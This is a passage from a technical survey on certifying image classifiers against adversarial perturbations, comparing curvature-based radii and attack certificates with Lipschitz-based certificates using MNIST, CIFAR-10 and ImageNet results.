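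These radii have a weaker guarantee than the others in this section. Their confidence intervals are exact only in the limit of many samples, and the experiments used a confidence level of 90%. In a separate check on 100 of the digit images, an attack succeeded inside the certified radius for two of them.

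## Can curvature also prove that an adversarial example exists?

Curvature can prove that an adversarial example exists if the margin is steep enough at the input. The certified radii use K to limit how fast the margin can bend downwards, but K also limits how fast it can bend upwards. A margin that falls steeply enough therefore cannot level off before it reaches zero. The distance within which it must reach zero is an upper bound on the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. Entesari and colleagues introduced this bound in 2024 and call it an attack certificate.

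### Deriving the attack certificate

The derivation starts from the upper limit on the margin that also capped the dual certificate:

g(x0 + δ) ≤ γ + ∇g(x0)·δ + (K/2)‖δ‖².

A certified radius has to hold for every perturbation, but an attack certificate needs only one perturbation that works. Take the δ of length ε that lowers the linear term most, which in ℓ2 points directly against the gradient. The linear term is then −bε, and

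g(x0 + δ) ≤ γ − bε + (K/2)ε².

The right-hand side falls from γ to its lowest value, γ − b²/(2K), at ε = b/K, and then rises again. It therefore reaches zero only if b² ≥ 2Kγ, and it first does so at

attack radius = (b − √(b² − 2Kγ)) / K.

The margin is positive at the input and zero or negative at this distance along the line, so the two classes must tie at or before this distance. If b² = 2Kγ exactly, the bound reaches zero but does not go below it, which proves a tie but not a misclassification.

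For γ = 1, b = 2 and K = 1, the closed-form radius is √6 − 2 ≈ 0.449 and the attack radius is 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586, so the distance to the boundary lies between them. For example, the margin 1 − 4sin(x/2) has these values of γ, b and K at x0 = 0, and its boundary is at x ≈ 0.505.

The attack certificate requires less information than the certified radius in two ways. First, it requires only one rival class, because the prediction changes as soon as any class overtakes the predicted one. Entesari and colleagues take the smallest attack radius over all the rivals that meet the condition, but the runner-up's radius alone would be a valid upper bound. Second, the curvature bound K has to hold only along one line segment, even if the margin bends more sharply elsewhere.

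### Why it often fails

An attack certificate exists if and only if τ ≤ 1, where τ = 2Kγ/b² is the same ratio that limited the gain from the iterative method. The table gives both radii as multiples of γ/b, the distance to the boundary if the margin were linear.

| τ = 2Kγ/b² | Closed-form radius | Attack radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
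| above 1 | below 0.83 | none |

When the attack certificate exists, the two radii are never more than a factor of 2.41 apart.

When τ is above 1, no formula that uses only γ, b and K can prove that an adversarial example exists, because a margin with the same three values might never reach zero. For example, the margin 0.625 − x + x²/2 at x0 = 0 has τ = 1.25, and its minimum is 0.125.

Where the margin is flat, its slope b is too small to meet the condition. For tanh(x), the attack certificate exists only for inputs within about 0.46 of the boundary. At x0 = 0.3, the lower and upper bounds on the distance to the boundary are 0.284 and 0.379. At x0 = 2, the slope is only 0.07 and τ is about 300, so the condition fails.

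Strong curvature, or a loose bound K on it, can also rule out an attack certificate altogether, whereas it only shrinks the closed-form radius. With the bound of 343,582 that Singla and Feizi computed for a four-layer network, an input with b = 5 would need a margin below 0.00004 to get an attack certificate.

Knowing the Hessian at the input can help. The cubic bound of Entesari and Fazlyab limits the margin from above and below, although they use it only for worst cases. For tanh at x0 = 0.6, τ is 1.63 and the quadratic bound can't prove that an adversarial example exists. The cubic bound, with 2 as the limit on how fast the Hessian can change, gives an attack radius of 0.656.

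### The range for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within ε. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on it. Attack certificates give an upper bound, because every image with an attack radius of at most ε has an adversarial example within ε.

Entesari and colleagues computed both bounds for a six-layer fully connected network they had trained with a curvature penalty. It classified 56.19% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) was 47.16%. They found attack certificates for 808 images, 645 of them within 36/255. Subtracting those 645 from the correctly classified images leaves 49.74% of the test set, so the robust accuracy at this radius lies between 47.16% and 49.74%.

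They also attacked the network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted ball. The network still classified 48.46% of the images correctly. Finding an adversarial example with PGD proves that one exists, so 48.46% is another, tighter upper bound on robust accuracy.

| Correctly classified images | Curvature certificates only | Certified radii and PGD |
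|---|---|---|
| Proven robust | 4,716 | 4,716 |
| Shown to have an adversarial example | 645 | 773 |
| Undecided | 258 | 130 |
| Range for robust accuracy | 47.16–49.74% | 47.16–48.46% |

Entesari and colleagues correctly conclude that the first range holds for any certification method, but their own PGD result halves its width. The attack certificates could narrow the range further only if they covered some images on which PGD failed, and the paper does not report whether they do.

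An attack certificate also identifies the point where the attack succeeds, so anyone can check it by running the network at that point, without knowing K. This check also accounts for rounding, which the proof ignores. A search along the gradient line from the input would find every adversarial example that these certificates prove to exist.

The certificates save computation. They reuse the γ, b and K from the closed-form radius, so they need no further passes through the network. After computing both radii for every image, one would need to run PGD on only the 258 undecided images instead of all 5,619 correctly classified ones.

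The savings depend on how the network was trained. Entesari and colleagues also tested a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. It classified about 5,000 test images correctly, but only about 150 of them (3%) had attack certificates, all with radii below 0.07. In such a network b is at most √2, so the condition requires γ ≤ 1/K. Only images with very small margins can meet it unless K is small.

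Later work on certificates still relies on search for the upper bound. Zhang and Frank used PGD to check their certified radii for digit rotation. For 18 of 100 images, the PGD distance reached the search limit of 5 pixels. For the other 82, it was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. The comparison cannot show how much of this gap comes from loose certificates and how much from adversarial examples that PGD missed.

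### Finding the worst point in a ball

Singla and Feizi's 2020 paper has an iterative counterpart, which they call the attack problem. It fixes a radius ρ and looks for the point within that ℓ2 distance where the margin against one rival is lowest. As with their dual method for radii, they replace the constraint with a multiplier η, which gives

q(η) = minimum over x of [g(x) + (η/2)(‖x − x0‖² − ρ²)].

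For η ≥ 0, the second term is zero or negative everywhere in the ball, so q(η) is at most the lowest margin there. By Theorem 2 of the paper, the inner problem is convex when η ≥ −m, where m is the lower bound on the Hessian's eigenvalues. With a single K, the condition is η ≥ K.

The theorem also gives a way to check whether the bound is exact. If the solution for the best η lies exactly ρ from the input, the second term is zero and q(η) equals the margin at that point. Since q(η) cannot exceed the lowest margin in the ball, no point in the ball has a lower margin.

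The algorithm has the same two loops as CRC, with the same limits on the number of steps. It raises η if the solution falls outside the ball and lowers η if it falls inside. Singla and Feizi mainly used the resulting points for training, in place of the original images.

They counted how often the test succeeded on MNIST at ρ = 0.5, with the runner-up as the rival.

| Network | Curvature penalty | Accuracy | Test succeeded |
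|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | none | 98.77% | 5.05% |
| 2 layers | 0.01 | 98.57% | 100% |
| 3 layers | none | 98.52% | 0% |
| 3 layers | 0.01 | 98.23% | 44.86% |
| 3 layers | 0.03 | 97.86% | 100% |
| 4 layers | none | 98.22% | 0% |
| 4 layers | 0.01 | 97.24% | 24.42% |
| 4 layers | 0.03 | 96.27% | 44.42% |
| 4 layers | 0.05 | 95.77% | 99.97% |
| 4 layers | 0.07 | 95.24% | 100% |

The paper labels all these networks as sigmoid. But the four-layer networks with penalties of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07 have the same accuracies as tanh networks in another table, so some labels may be wrong.

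The size of K explains most of the pattern. At the worst point, the gradient of the function inside the minimum is zero, so the norm of the margin's gradient equals ηρ. Since η must be at least K, the test can succeed only if this norm is at least Kρ, which is K/2 here. Without a penalty, K averaged 72 for two layers and 3,295 for three, so the norm would typically have to be at least about 36 for two layers and 1,650 for three. With a penalty of 0.03 on the two-layer network, K averaged 2.9, so the required minimum was about 1.5.

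The same penalised networks passed CRC's exactness test on at most 44.17% of images, because that test uses r* in place of ρ and the boundary is usually much further away than 0.5. On similar networks with a penalty of 0.01, certified radii averaged between 1.06 and 1.55.

The paper calls these percentages attack success rates, but they measure how often the algorithm found the lowest margin in the ball. That margin is still positive for most images, so their predictions do not change.

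For an image that passes, the sign of this lowest margin shows whether the runner-up can win within ρ. Every image passed on the two-layer network with a penalty of 0.01, so certified accuracy there should equal the true robust accuracy against the runner-up. Singla and Feizi report 95.59% certified accuracy and 96.28% accuracy under PGD. If all the optimisations converged, PGD missed adversarial examples for about 0.7% of the images, but unfinished optimisations could also explain the difference.

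### What the formula and the optimisation deliver

The formula gives a distance within which an adversarial example must exist. It works in any ℓp norm and needs one gradient per rival class. If b² < 2Kγ, it gives no such distance.

The optimisation answers a different question, namely how low the margin can go within a chosen ℓ2 distance. It takes up to 600 gradient evaluations per rival, but even a run that fails the exactness test can be useful:

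- If q(η) is positive, the rival cannot win anywhere in the ball. Dividing q(η) by η gives the Lagrangian from the dual method for radii, with multiplier 1/η, minus ½ρ². So q(η) is positive for some permitted η exactly when the dual certificate exceeds ρ.
- If the returned point lies in the ball and has a negative margin, it is an adversarial example, whether or not it is the worst one.

For the margin 1 − 4sin(x/2), the closed-form formulas cannot determine whether a ball contains an adversarial example if its radius is between 0.449 and 0.586. At radius ρ = 0.5, the optimisation finds a lowest margin of 0.010, so the ball contains no adversarial example. At ρ = 0.55, it finds a lowest margin of −0.086, so the ball does contain one.

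The optimisation can also find the decision boundary when the formula gives no attack certificate. For example, the margin 1 − 1.8sin(x/2) at x0 = 0 has τ = 1.11, which rules out a certificate, but CRC finds the boundary exactly, at 1.178.

In ℓ2, an attack certificate with τ ≤ ¾ shows in advance that CRC will find the exact distance to the boundary. The attack radius is then at most b/(2K), so the boundary is within b/(2K) of the input, and CRC's exactness test succeeds whenever this is true. For these inputs, the formula's upper and lower bounds differ by at most 55%, and CRC with the same global K closes that gap, apart from numerical error.

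## Do curvature certificates beat certificates based on the Lipschitz constant alone?

Whether curvature certificates beat those based on the Lipschitz constant alone depends mostly on how the network was trained. They can certify much larger radii if training penalises the curvature bound K, but on ordinary deep networks their radii are usually much smaller. The networks with the highest certified accuracy today are certified using only the Lipschitz constant.

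### Where the two radii cross

Let r0 = γ/L be the Lipschitz radius. The quadratic lower bound on the margin, γ − br − (K/2)r², falls steadily and reaches zero at the closed-form radius, so that radius is at least r0 exactly when the bound is still non-negative at r0. That gives

K ≤ 2(γ − b·r0) / r0².

Entesari and colleagues prove this condition in their Proposition 2.2. For a single rival class, the right-hand side simplifies to 2L(L − b)/γ. If γ = 1, b = 1 and L = 3, the Lipschitz radius is ⅓ and the threshold is K = 12. At K = 12, the closed form gives the same radius, (−1 + √25)/12 = ⅓.

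The Lipschitz certificate uses L as the rate at which the margin falls over the whole distance. The curvature certificate uses a rate that starts at b and grows by K per unit of distance, so the average rate over r0 is b + K·r0/2. The closed-form radius is larger than the Lipschitz radius when this average is below L.

Curvature certificates therefore do best near the decision boundary, where the slope has little distance over which to increase. With b = 1 and L = 3, the threshold on K is 120 for a margin of 0.1 but only 2.4 for a margin of 5. If the margin already falls at the maximum rate at the input, b = L and the threshold is zero, so a curvature bound cannot help.

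L and K are proven bounds, and a loose L makes curvature look better than it is. Doubling L from 3 to 6 in the example raises the threshold for K from 12 to 60. For the adversarially trained sigmoid networks of Singla and Feizi, K averaged 72 with two layers and 343,582 with four. At an input with γ = b = 5, the closed-form curvature radius would be larger than the Lipschitz radius if the proven L were above about 16 for the two-layer network or about 930 for the four-layer one.

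With several rivals, r0 is the smallest Lipschitz radius over all of them, and the condition has to hold for every rival.

### Using both certificates

If both constants are valid, it is sound to compute both radii and keep the larger, because each certificate proves that the margin stays positive inside a ball of its radius around the input. Underestimating a constant inflates the corresponding radius, so keeping the larger radius favours the certificate with the underestimated constant.

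We should compare the Lipschitz and curvature radii against each rival class before taking the minimum over rivals. Suppose the Lipschitz and curvature radii are 0.5 and 0.3 against one rival, and 0.3 and 0.5 against another. Each method alone certifies a radius of 0.3, but using the larger radius against each rival certifies 0.5.

Randomised smoothing needs more care because its certificates can fail with a small probability. If two such certificates each fail with probability at most 0.1%, the larger may fail with probability up to 0.2%.

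We can do better than the larger of the two radii. At distance u from the input, the slope is at most b + Ku and also at most L. The combined bound uses the first limit until it reaches L and the second from there on. If γ is at most (L² − b²)/(2K), the bound reaches zero before the switch, and the radius is the closed form. Otherwise it is

γ/L + (L − b)² / (2KL).

This formula follows from the two slope limits, though Entesari and colleagues do not use it. It requires an L that holds at every point within the radius, so an L anchored at the input is not enough. The table gives the radii for γ = 1, b = 1 and L = 3.

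| K | Lipschitz radius | Closed-form radius | Combined radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 12 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.389 |
| 40 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.350 |
| 400 | 0.333 | 0.068 | 0.335 |

The combined radius improves most where the two methods are about equally good. When K is very loose, the combined radius is barely larger than the Lipschitz radius.

### What a curvature penalty changes on MNIST

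Singla and Feizi compared CRC with CROWN, not with γ/L. CROWN puts linear bounds on each neuron, and its bounds are usually much tighter than those from a Lipschitz constant obtained by multiplying layer norms. The networks below have sigmoid units, and the radii are averages.

| Network | Training | CROWN | CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | standard | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 2 layers | curvature penalty | 0.325 | 0.847 |
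| 4 layers | standard | 0.195 | 0.0045 |
| 4 layers | curvature penalty | 0.406 | 1.053 |

On the four-layer network, the average CRC radius was about a fortieth of CROWN's with standard training and 2.6 times CROWN's with the penalty. The penalty roughly doubled the CROWN radius but multiplied the CRC radius by more than 200, so most of the reversal came from the smaller K.

The penalty is a multiple of K added to the usual training loss. K depends on the norms of the weight matrices. The derivative of a matrix's norm with respect to its entries is uvᵀ, where v is the unit vector that the matrix stretches most and u is the direction in which it sends v. Singla and Feizi keep these vectors from one training step to the next and update them with one round of power iteration, because the weights change little in one step.

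A penalty on K alone would achieve nothing. Halving every class score halves K, but it also halves γ and b, so the radius stays the same. The classification loss prevents this by raising the margins while the penalty lowers the curvature.

Curvature-based Robust Training (CRT) combines a curvature penalty with training on the lowest-margin points from the attack optimisation. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose with each of these two changes.

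| Network | Training | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | standard | 98.37% | 54.17% |
| 2 layers | curvature penalty | 98.08% | 83.53% |
| 2 layers | CRT | 98.57% | 95.59% |
| 3 layers | standard | 98.37% | 0.00% |
| 3 layers | curvature penalty | 97.71% | 88.33% |
| 3 layers | CRT | 97.23% | 94.99% |
| 4 layers | standard | 98.39% | 0.00% |
| 4 layers | curvature penalty | 97.41% | 89.61% |
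| 4 layers | CRT | 97.83% | 93.41% |

The penalty alone accounts for most of the gain on the deeper networks, and no network lost more than 1.2 percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

Singla and Feizi also compared CRT with COAP and CROWN-IBP, two methods that train networks to have tight provable output bounds. They used a radius of 1.58, and the last column gives the better of those two methods' results.

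| Data set | Layers | CRT | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 69.79% | 44.96% |
| MNIST | 3 | 57.78% | 44.74% |
| MNIST | 4 | 53.19% | 44.66% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 54.39% | 48.61% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 53.4% | 48.69% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 49.6% | 48.08% |

CRT's lead shrinks as the networks get deeper on both data sets, as one would expect if the looseness of K still matters after training. The CRT networks also had higher ordinary accuracy. For example, the two-layer MNIST network reached 98.68%, compared with 89.49% for the best competing method.

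The compared systems differ in more than their certificates. The CRT networks use softplus, the best rivals use ReLU, and each system has its own training procedure. Checking every other class, not only the runner-up, could also lower the CRT figures. That matters little for a 25-point lead, but it could erase the 1.5-point lead on four-layer Fashion-MNIST networks.

### Putting the certificate in the training loss

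Penalising K increases the certified radius only indirectly. Entesari and colleagues propose a loss that rewards large radii directly. For every correctly classified image, it adds a term such as e⁻ʳ, where r is the closed-form radius. This term falls as r grows, and fastest when r is small, so training concentrates on the images closest to losing their certificates.

Gradient descent can use this term because the closed form is differentiable. With s = √(b² + 2Kγ), the derivatives are

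∂r/∂γ = 1/s, ∂r/∂b = −r/s and ∂r/∂K = −r²/(2s).

For γ = 1, b = 1 and K = 4, the derivatives of the radius with respect to γ, b and K are about 0.33, −0.17 and −0.042. Training can therefore increase the radius by raising the margin, reducing the slope at the image or lowering the curvature bound. The dual certificate's derivatives are available only after the optimisation has found its solution, which may take hundreds of gradient evaluations.

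Even the closed form takes a lot of computation to train with. Its slope b is a derivative of the network, so training has to differentiate a second time for every image and rival class. Entesari and colleagues instead penalised K, which depends only on the weights, so one calculation covers a whole batch.

The penalty takes even less computation with 1-Lipschitz layers, for which K is just the sum of the layers' own curvature constants.

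In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Entesari and colleagues adjusted the penalty's strength after every batch, raising it when the average training accuracy was above 60% and lowering it when the accuracy was below. They intended 0.01 to be the lowest strength, but the printed formula uses a minimum where it should use a maximum, which would make 0.01 the highest. The rule trades any accuracy above about 60% for lower curvature, which helps explain why the penalised networks in the next table have ordinary accuracies between 53% and 62%.

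### The CIFAR-10 comparison

The main table in Entesari and colleagues' paper compares their method, CCRC, with two Lipschitz-based methods, CRM and SLL, at radii of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. CRM trains for large margins while limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, and SLL builds the network from residual layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

| Architecture | Method | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
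|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| 6 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | CCRC | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| 6 fully connected layers | CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| 6 fully connected layers | CCRC | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
| 1-Lipschitz, 3 convolutional and 1 fully connected layer | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
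| 1-Lipschitz, 3 convolutional and 1 fully connected layer | SLL with CCRC | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The same architectures with standard training had no certified images at any of these radii. The curvature method had higher ordinary and certified accuracy than CRM in every column, and its certified accuracy was 9 to 17 points higher.

The 1-Lipschitz result is less clear. Certified accuracy at 108/255 rose from 26.5% to 31.6%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 57.2% to 53.2%. A similar trade is possible when training without a curvature bound. Brau and colleagues explain that raising the temperature in the loss commonly used for 1-Lipschitz networks increases certified accuracy at large radii and lowers ordinary accuracy. Showing that curvature improved the trade-off would require comparing networks with the same ordinary accuracy, or varying the settings of both methods.

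The two networks in each pair of rows were trained with different losses, so their weights differ. Their activation functions probably differ too, since SLL layers normally use ReLU and a curvature certificate needs a smooth function. The table therefore measures the combined effect of training and certificate.

An appendix compares the certificates alone by computing both radii on the same six-layer fully connected network, trained with the curvature penalty. The curvature radius was larger for every test image. But the training had reduced K without directly penalising L, which favours the curvature certificate. The reverse experiment would compute both radii on a smooth network trained for a small Lipschitz constant.

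### CRC on top of a Lipschitz network

In their 2022 paper, Singla and Feizi combined the two approaches by using CRC to certify only a small softplus network on top of a 1-Lipschitz convolutional one. These were the best results on CIFAR-10 across their networks:

| | Earlier networks | With CRC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.78% | 79.57% |
| Certified at 36/255 | 63.31% | 67.13% |
| Certified at 72/255 | 46.42% | 53.17% |
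| Certified at 108/255 | 31.53% | 38.60% |

On CIFAR-100, the best certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose from 34.52% to 39.27%. Both sets of results were state of the art for deterministic certificates in 2022.

The gain was largest on the deepest networks. As depth increased from 15 to 40 layers, certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 62.75% to 55.74% without CRC, but only from 66.99% to 65.51% with it. The new version also had different pooling layers, so these figures do not isolate CRC's effect. An appendix gives results with each change added separately.

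The certificates also needed a correction because the convolutional layers were only approximately orthogonal, so each could have a Lipschitz constant slightly above 1. Singla and Feizi estimated these constants by power iteration and divided every radius by the product of the estimates. Power iteration can underestimate the constants, so a strict proof would also have to bound the error.

### Deterministic certification in 2025 and 2026

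The strongest recent results in ℓ2 come from much larger networks that are 1-Lipschitz by design. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve distances exactly, and an optimiser that keeps the matrices orthogonal during training. The network mixes information from neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some features by one position instead of using convolutions. It certifies each image by dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant.

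The first four rows below cover networks trained only on CIFAR-10, and the last two cover networks also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
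| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO, generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The SLL row shows how much scale and training matter. SLL layers reached 45.0% at 36/255 in the one-million-parameter network of Entesari and colleagues and 64.8% here, a far larger difference than the 1.6 points that the curvature method added at this radius. The 2022 CRC result of 67.13%, which Hu and colleagues leave out of their comparison, would fall between SLL and BRONet.

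No network is best at every radius. Among networks trained without generated images, AOL (2022) certifies 49.0% at radius 108/255, more than LipNeXt, but its ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison reached 40.7% certified accuracy at that radius with the help of generated images, which LipNeXt did not use. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt reaches 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for the earlier network.

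Brau and colleagues raise the concern that LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic to save computation, so whether the Lipschitz constant behind its guarantee is valid depends on rounding throughout training and certification.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) also names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the state of the art for ℓ2 perturbations. Of the two, only Lipschitz networks give deterministic certificates.

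For ℓ∞ perturbations, the best method depends on the radius. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods "the unquestioned state-of-the-art" on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports 40.39% certified accuracy at that radius for the Lipschitz-based SortNet and 35.84% for its own method, AD-Cert. At 2/255, however, AD-Cert reaches 65.08% and SortNet 56.94%. Curvature bounds are especially disadvantaged in ℓ∞, because converting from ℓ2 multiplies K by 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

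### Why the leading networks do not use curvature

None of these leading networks appears to use a curvature certificate, and LipNeXt could not use one without changing its activation function. That function replaces some of its inputs with their absolute values, so its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero and no finite K exists.

The kink lets the network preserve gradients without being linear. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies large radii only if its margins can change at close to the maximum rate, so its designers want layers that do not shrink gradients. An activation function that acts on one number at a time preserves gradients everywhere only if its slope is always 1 or −1. A smooth function cannot jump between those slopes, so it would have to be a straight line, which would make the network linear.

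When such a design succeeds, curvature information can improve the certificate only slightly. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, two-class networks whose score has a gradient of norm 1 around the boundary. The score then equals the distance to the boundary, so the Lipschitz certificate is exact. In the crossover condition, b equals L and the threshold for K is zero.

The Lipschitz certificate also avoids the backward passes that the closed form needs, one for each rival class, or 999 for an ImageNet image. In practice, many of these passes can be skipped because the rival's Lipschitz radius already exceeds the required radius.

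The 2022 design avoids some of these obstacles because it needs a finite K only for the small network at the end. The same kind of network could be placed on top of LipNeXt and certified with CRC or the closed form, even though LipNeXt's own layers have kinks. Whether this would raise certified accuracy is an open question.
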